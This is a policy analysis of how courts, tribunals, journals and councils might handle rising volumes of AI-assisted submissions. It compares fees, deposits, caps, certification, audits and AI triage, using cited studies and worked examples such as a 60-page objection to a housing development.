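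1. Anyone who makes a claim already bears the burden of persuasion, whoever or whatever wrote the text.
2. Recipients can already reject unsupported claims and punish dishonest ones.
3. If weak claims still fail and good ones still succeed, the rules are working.

A burden of persuasion protects defendants only if someone checks whether the claimant has met it. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles Superior Court, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Even when the defendant doesn't respond, the plaintiff must meet certain legal requirements to win. The researchers found that 4% of the cases they reviewed had defects that should have prevented a default judgment altogether, such as missing essential documents. In 10%, the plaintiff should have received less money. Overworked courts miss errors like these whether or not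 a machine wrote the complaint.

Rejecting bad claims also takes time when the recipient must respond. Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, used to receive slightly more than 30,000 cases a year. It received about 44,000 in 2024–25 and expected at least 50,000 the following year. In *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, Tomlinson and Meers (2026) quote its president, who said that performance had started to slip and that AI was the only reasonable explanation, but they respond that the cause isn't yet clear. Whatever the cause, people can wait too long for a decision even if the tribunal decides every case correctly.

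The third premise depends on the rules staying the same if nobody rewrites them. Abramowicz (2026) argues that legal procedure and doctrine depend, often implicitly, on what litigation costs. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, describes "legal thermostats", the adjustments that judges and legislatures make when caseloads threaten to overwhelm the courts. Judges might, for instance, demand stronger evidence or dismiss more injuries as trivial. A person who got into court with a chatbot's help would then face a heavier burden of persuasion. This is a prediction, and the small rise in dismissals that Shah and Levy found is not enough to show that such a change has begun.

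### The case for moving the cost back to submitters

Supporters of this approach argue that:

1. A careless submitter makes other people do work that the submitter should have done.
2. The submitter can usually do that work more cheaply.
3. Making submitters bear the cost deters weak submissions more than good ones.

*AI Debt* (2026) develops the first premise by comparing unchecked text to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that someone must fix later. When people produce text faster than they check it, unchecked text accumulates, and a judge, teacher or colleague often has to check it instead. The proposed remedies include review gates, automated citation tests and rights for recipients.

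Silbey and Hartzog's *AI Slop* proposes a three-part test for objectionable machine output: it takes little effort to produce, places a disproportionate burden on its recipients and tends to degrade the field it enters. Each part is a matter of degree. Quality is not part of the test, as ComplexDiscovery's *Law professors propose a three-part test for what counts as AI slop* (2026) explains, so a polished report that nobody takes responsibility for may count as slop when a clumsy first draft does not.

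The best objection to the first premise is that creating work for someone isn't always wrong. A valid disability claim takes hours to assess, but assessing it is the benefits office's job. Silbey and Hartzog allow for useful automation. Automatic earthquake alerts take little effort and leave recipients to deal with any errors, but they don't make public information worse. The test is then whether a text degrades its field, which a clerk can hardly judge from one document because the damage comes from thousands.

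The second premise holds for fabricated citations but often fails for legal reasoning, where a judge may see at once what an untrained person would need a lawyer to explain.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim 2026) gives the third premise a mathematical basis. In its model of peer review, an editor can see the scope of a project but not how good the researcher is. Ambitious projects used to be hard for weaker researchers to imitate. As production gets easier, the editor has to demand ever larger projects to tell researchers apart, and these take reviewers longer to check. Eventually the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. In a version with two types of researcher, a submission fee that rises with scope can solve the problem once production is easy enough.

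A submission fee screens out weak work only if people know roughly how good their submissions are. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey of authors at a large computer science conference that accepted about 25% of papers. The median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance. Authors that confident may pay the fee for a bad paper, and some people with good papers may be unable to afford it.

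### The case for adding capacity

The argument for expansion is that:

1. Many of the new submissions come from people with good claims who would previously have given up.
2. Institutions can increase their capacity to deal with them, partly by using AI.
3. Making it harder to submit would mainly hurt the people with good claims.

Arbel cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year, compared with roughly 100 million cases in state courts. Those problems wouldn't necessarily be winning cases. Arbel also points out that the obstacles that kept them out of court kept out abusive claims too, and says nobody can confidently predict the balance between the two.

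The second premise looks weakest when two sides are competing. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that if both sides work faster, each may do more work. When documents went digital, American litigants used the extra material to impose more work on their opponents. Judges can also read only so fast without losing oversight. Journals have a similar problem with volunteer reviewers. Achim cites figures showing that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Since invitations more than doubled, the number accepted probably didn't fall, but it didn't keep pace with demand.

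The third premise doesn't account for long waits, which are also a barrier to bringing a claim. A worker who needs unpaid wages this month may give up on a tribunal that takes a year, just as they might if it charged a fee they couldn't afford.

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* suggests reducing the need for separate claims. The British charity runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes freedom-of-information requests and the answers, so one person's request can save others from asking. Where a benefit is purely private, mySociety recommends rationing openly by criteria that match the service's purpose. In disputes where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as planning, it wants early collaboration to replace duelling documents.

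Sharing answers works well for information, but a benefits claimant needs a decision about their own case. TNO's *When AI floods government services* (2026) points out that some offices could pay eligible people automatically, without an application. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such reforms can take years and often need new legislation. Governments can introduce a fee or a limit much sooner, so they may do so even if they would prefer to redesign the service. Collaboration also leaves some planning disputes unresolved, because a neighbour who wants no building at all still has a reason to send objections.

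### People who could not write the argument themselves

Arbel describes Eloisa Veles, a housekeeper in New York whose employers promised her $600 a week but paid $300. To sue, she would have had to recognise that being "stiffed", as she put it, was a legal wrong, work out who was responsible and state her claim in terms a court would accept. An hour with a lawyer at the average American rate of $292 would have cost almost as much as a week's missing pay. A chatbot could help her with all three steps.

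In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that rich people have long paid for help with writing, and that everyone should have it. They judge uses of AI by who gains power. A citizen who uses it to tell a legislator about their life gains a voice that lobbyists already had, while a company that uses it to invent hundreds of citizens gains still more power over everyone else. A rule against machine-generated text would treat both uses the same way.

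Schneier and Sanders call the contest between machine-written submissions and the software that screens them an arms race, and they don't expect the screening software to win outright. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions because so many were machine-written. It later reopened with a way of separating machine-written stories from human ones, but nobody knows how long that will work.

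Some evidence suggests that people in less educated areas use language models slightly more for help with writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated that, in the third quarter of 2024, models helped write 19.9% of consumer finance complaints from areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% of those from areas with more. The gap is small, and the figures compare areas rather than the individuals who complained.

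The fairness objection is convincing against bans and rules that reward legal polish. It is less convincing as an objection to all new rules, because some protect people without lawyers. If a court makes a company attach its documents, that helps a debtor facing one of the bulk claims that Georgetown Law criticises. Someone like Veles could meet a similar requirement with her text messages and a list of what she was paid, since neither takes legal training.

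Requiring people to prove that they are human is much harder to justify. In *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, Branum (2026) argues that an identity check can show that a person exists, but not that they wrote or endorsed a particular text. The check also takes away anonymity and shuts out people without acceptable documents. Millions of Americans of voting age have no current government photo ID.

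### How the instruments compare

The table gives the main effects of each instrument. Volume means the number of submissions.

| Instrument | Whose cost changes | Reduces volume or length? | How to evade it | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee or refundable deposit | Submitter pays more | Volume | Combine several claims in one filing | People without spare cash |
| Cap on number | Submitter must choose | Volume | Use another person's name | People with many good claims |
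| Cap on length | Submitter edits, recipient reads less | Length | Split the text or attach the rest | People with complicated cases |
| Certification with penalties | Submitter checks more | Both, indirectly | Sign without checking | People afraid of an honest mistake |
| Paying the other side's checking costs | Submitter pays for the recipient's work | Both | Have no money to collect | Poor people with uncertain claims |
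| Showing understanding | Submitter prepares, recipient may have to listen | Mainly volume | Rehearse with a chatbot | Nervous speakers, some disabled people |
| Rejection without a full reply | Recipient writes less | Neither directly | Submit again | People who put a good point badly |
| Random audits | Recipient checks fewer submissions | Neither directly | Gamble on not being picked | Honest people who make errors |
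| Triage by AI | Recipient reads less | Neither, but speeds up sorting | Write for the software | People with unusual cases or wording |

A refundable deposit discourages weak claims almost as much as a fee of the same size, and people with good claims get their money back. In the earlier model, drafting takes 0.2 hours and success is worth 20 hours. A fee worth 4 hours' work raises the chance of success a writer needs from 1% to 21%. If the recipient refunds the money to successful writers, the required chance is still 17.5%. Writers do need the money up front, though, and Schmitz and colleagues note that many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications. A flat deposit, like the fee Australia considered for information requests, is also the same for a two-page submission as for a sixty-page one.

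Lawford's formulas show when a cap on submissions works better than a fee, and when it works worse. Suppose each author has ten papers with values spread randomly between 0 and 1, and a journal can review an average of two per author. If the journal sets a cap of two, everyone sends their best two, with an average value of about 0.86. If it charges a fee that is equally burdensome for everyone, authors send only papers worth more than 0.8, with an average value of 0.90. The fee does better because an author with four excellent papers can send them all.

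Suppose half the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee, perhaps because their universities won't pay it. A fee that keeps the total the same then stops them from submitting at all. The other half send four papers each, and the average value falls to 0.80. The cap now works better than the fee, provided authors can rank their own papers. Lawford cites evidence from ICML that authors' rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

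The easiest way to get around a cap on submissions per author is to submit under more names. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that researchers would take their names off low-priority papers and let their co-authors submit them. *California Management Review* added a fee in September 2026 after finding its caps inadequate.

A length cap saves reading time only if parties can't move the excess text into an attachment. Kostakos's proposed split avoids this problem because only machines would have to read the appendix.

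Certification works best when signers can check what they certify and recipients can disprove it. "I have opened every source cited here" meets that standard, while "I wrote this without AI" usually doesn't. The Fair Work Commission is adding an AI disclosure question to its forms, but people may not answer it honestly, as the curl software project found.

A penalty for false certification has to be large if audits are rare. Suppose a cheat gains the equivalent of 20 hours' work when nobody checks, and the office audits one submission in ten. The penalty must then exceed about 180 hours' work to outweigh the expected gain from cheating. That might be reasonable for a company that submits thousands of comments, but it could ruin a poor person who made an honest mistake. Audits also suit records of consent better than benefit claims, because every claimant needs a decision.

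A more direct way to deal with the cost of checking is to make submitters pay it. In one version of Achim's model, researchers buy review time in a competitive market, and lower production costs then leave society better off even after subtracting the cost of review. In court, ordering a party to pay only for avoidable work, such as an opponent's search for invented cases, is fairer than making every loser pay. But the opponent still has to do the work first and can't recover money from someone who has none.

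Tests of understanding can create work for the recipient too. STOC's video rule mostly avoids this, but a council officer who phoned 1,000 objectors for ten minutes each would need 167 hours. Calling only those whose submissions might change the decision would be more practical.

Recipients can also save time by explaining less. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes reviewing conference papers in stages, starting with an optional AI gate. One author from each submission would serve as a reader, and papers eliminated before the final stage would get no written review. mySociety reports that the British Academy scores grant applications and then chooses partly at random among those above a cut-off, which avoids fine distinctions between them. Under filing bans and Wikipedia's presumptive removal, nobody even has to read the text before rejecting it. A rejected author may never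 learn what was wrong, which matters much more for a benefit claim than for a conference paper.

AI triage can handle large volumes and long documents, but a model's decision might depend on the writing instead of the facts. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) investigates this risk in AI decisions on complaints to banks. Having software look for a specific defect and letting a person decide is safer, and the default judgment researchers propose using it this way. For example, a benefits office could have software flag a missing payslip and ask the claimant for it before anyone rejects the claim.

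### Two rules applied to a 60-page objection

Suppose a developer wants to build twelve flats. A resident asks a chatbot to write an objection and sends the council 60 pages containing 45 points. Most are irrelevant or wrong, but on page 47 she mentions that a drain under the site floods every winter. She has a photograph, and the developer's plans rely on that drain.

If a planning officer takes two minutes to read each page and ten minutes to check each point, the objection takes nine and a half hours. The council could require a £100 deposit, refundable if the objection raises a relevant point, or it could limit objections to five pages. If five pages leave room for four points, the officer would need 50 minutes.

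| Rule and what the resident does | Officer's time | Does the council learn about the drain? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit: she pays | 9.5 hours | Yes |
| Deposit: she can't afford it | None | No |
| Five-page limit: she keeps the drain | 50 minutes | Yes |
| Five-page limit: she leaves it out | 50 minutes | No |

The deposit does not shorten the objection, and its effect depends on whether she has £100, which has no bearing on whether the drain floods. The page limit makes her choose what matters, which she is well placed to do because she lives there. If she leaves the choice to the chatbot, it may keep the impressive legal citations and leave out the drain. The council could reduce that risk by asking on its form what she has seen at the site that the plans don't show.

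The page limit works less well when many people object. If 1,000 residents each send five pages with four points, the officer needs about 833 hours to check them individually. A deposit that deterred nine in ten residents would cut this to 83 hours, but the council wouldn't know whether the other 900 had nothing useful to say or couldn't afford the deposit. With the deposit but no page limit, 100 objections of 60 pages each would take 950 hours. The officer could save much of this time by grouping repeated points and answering each one once, but someone would still have to look through every objection for the photograph of the drain.
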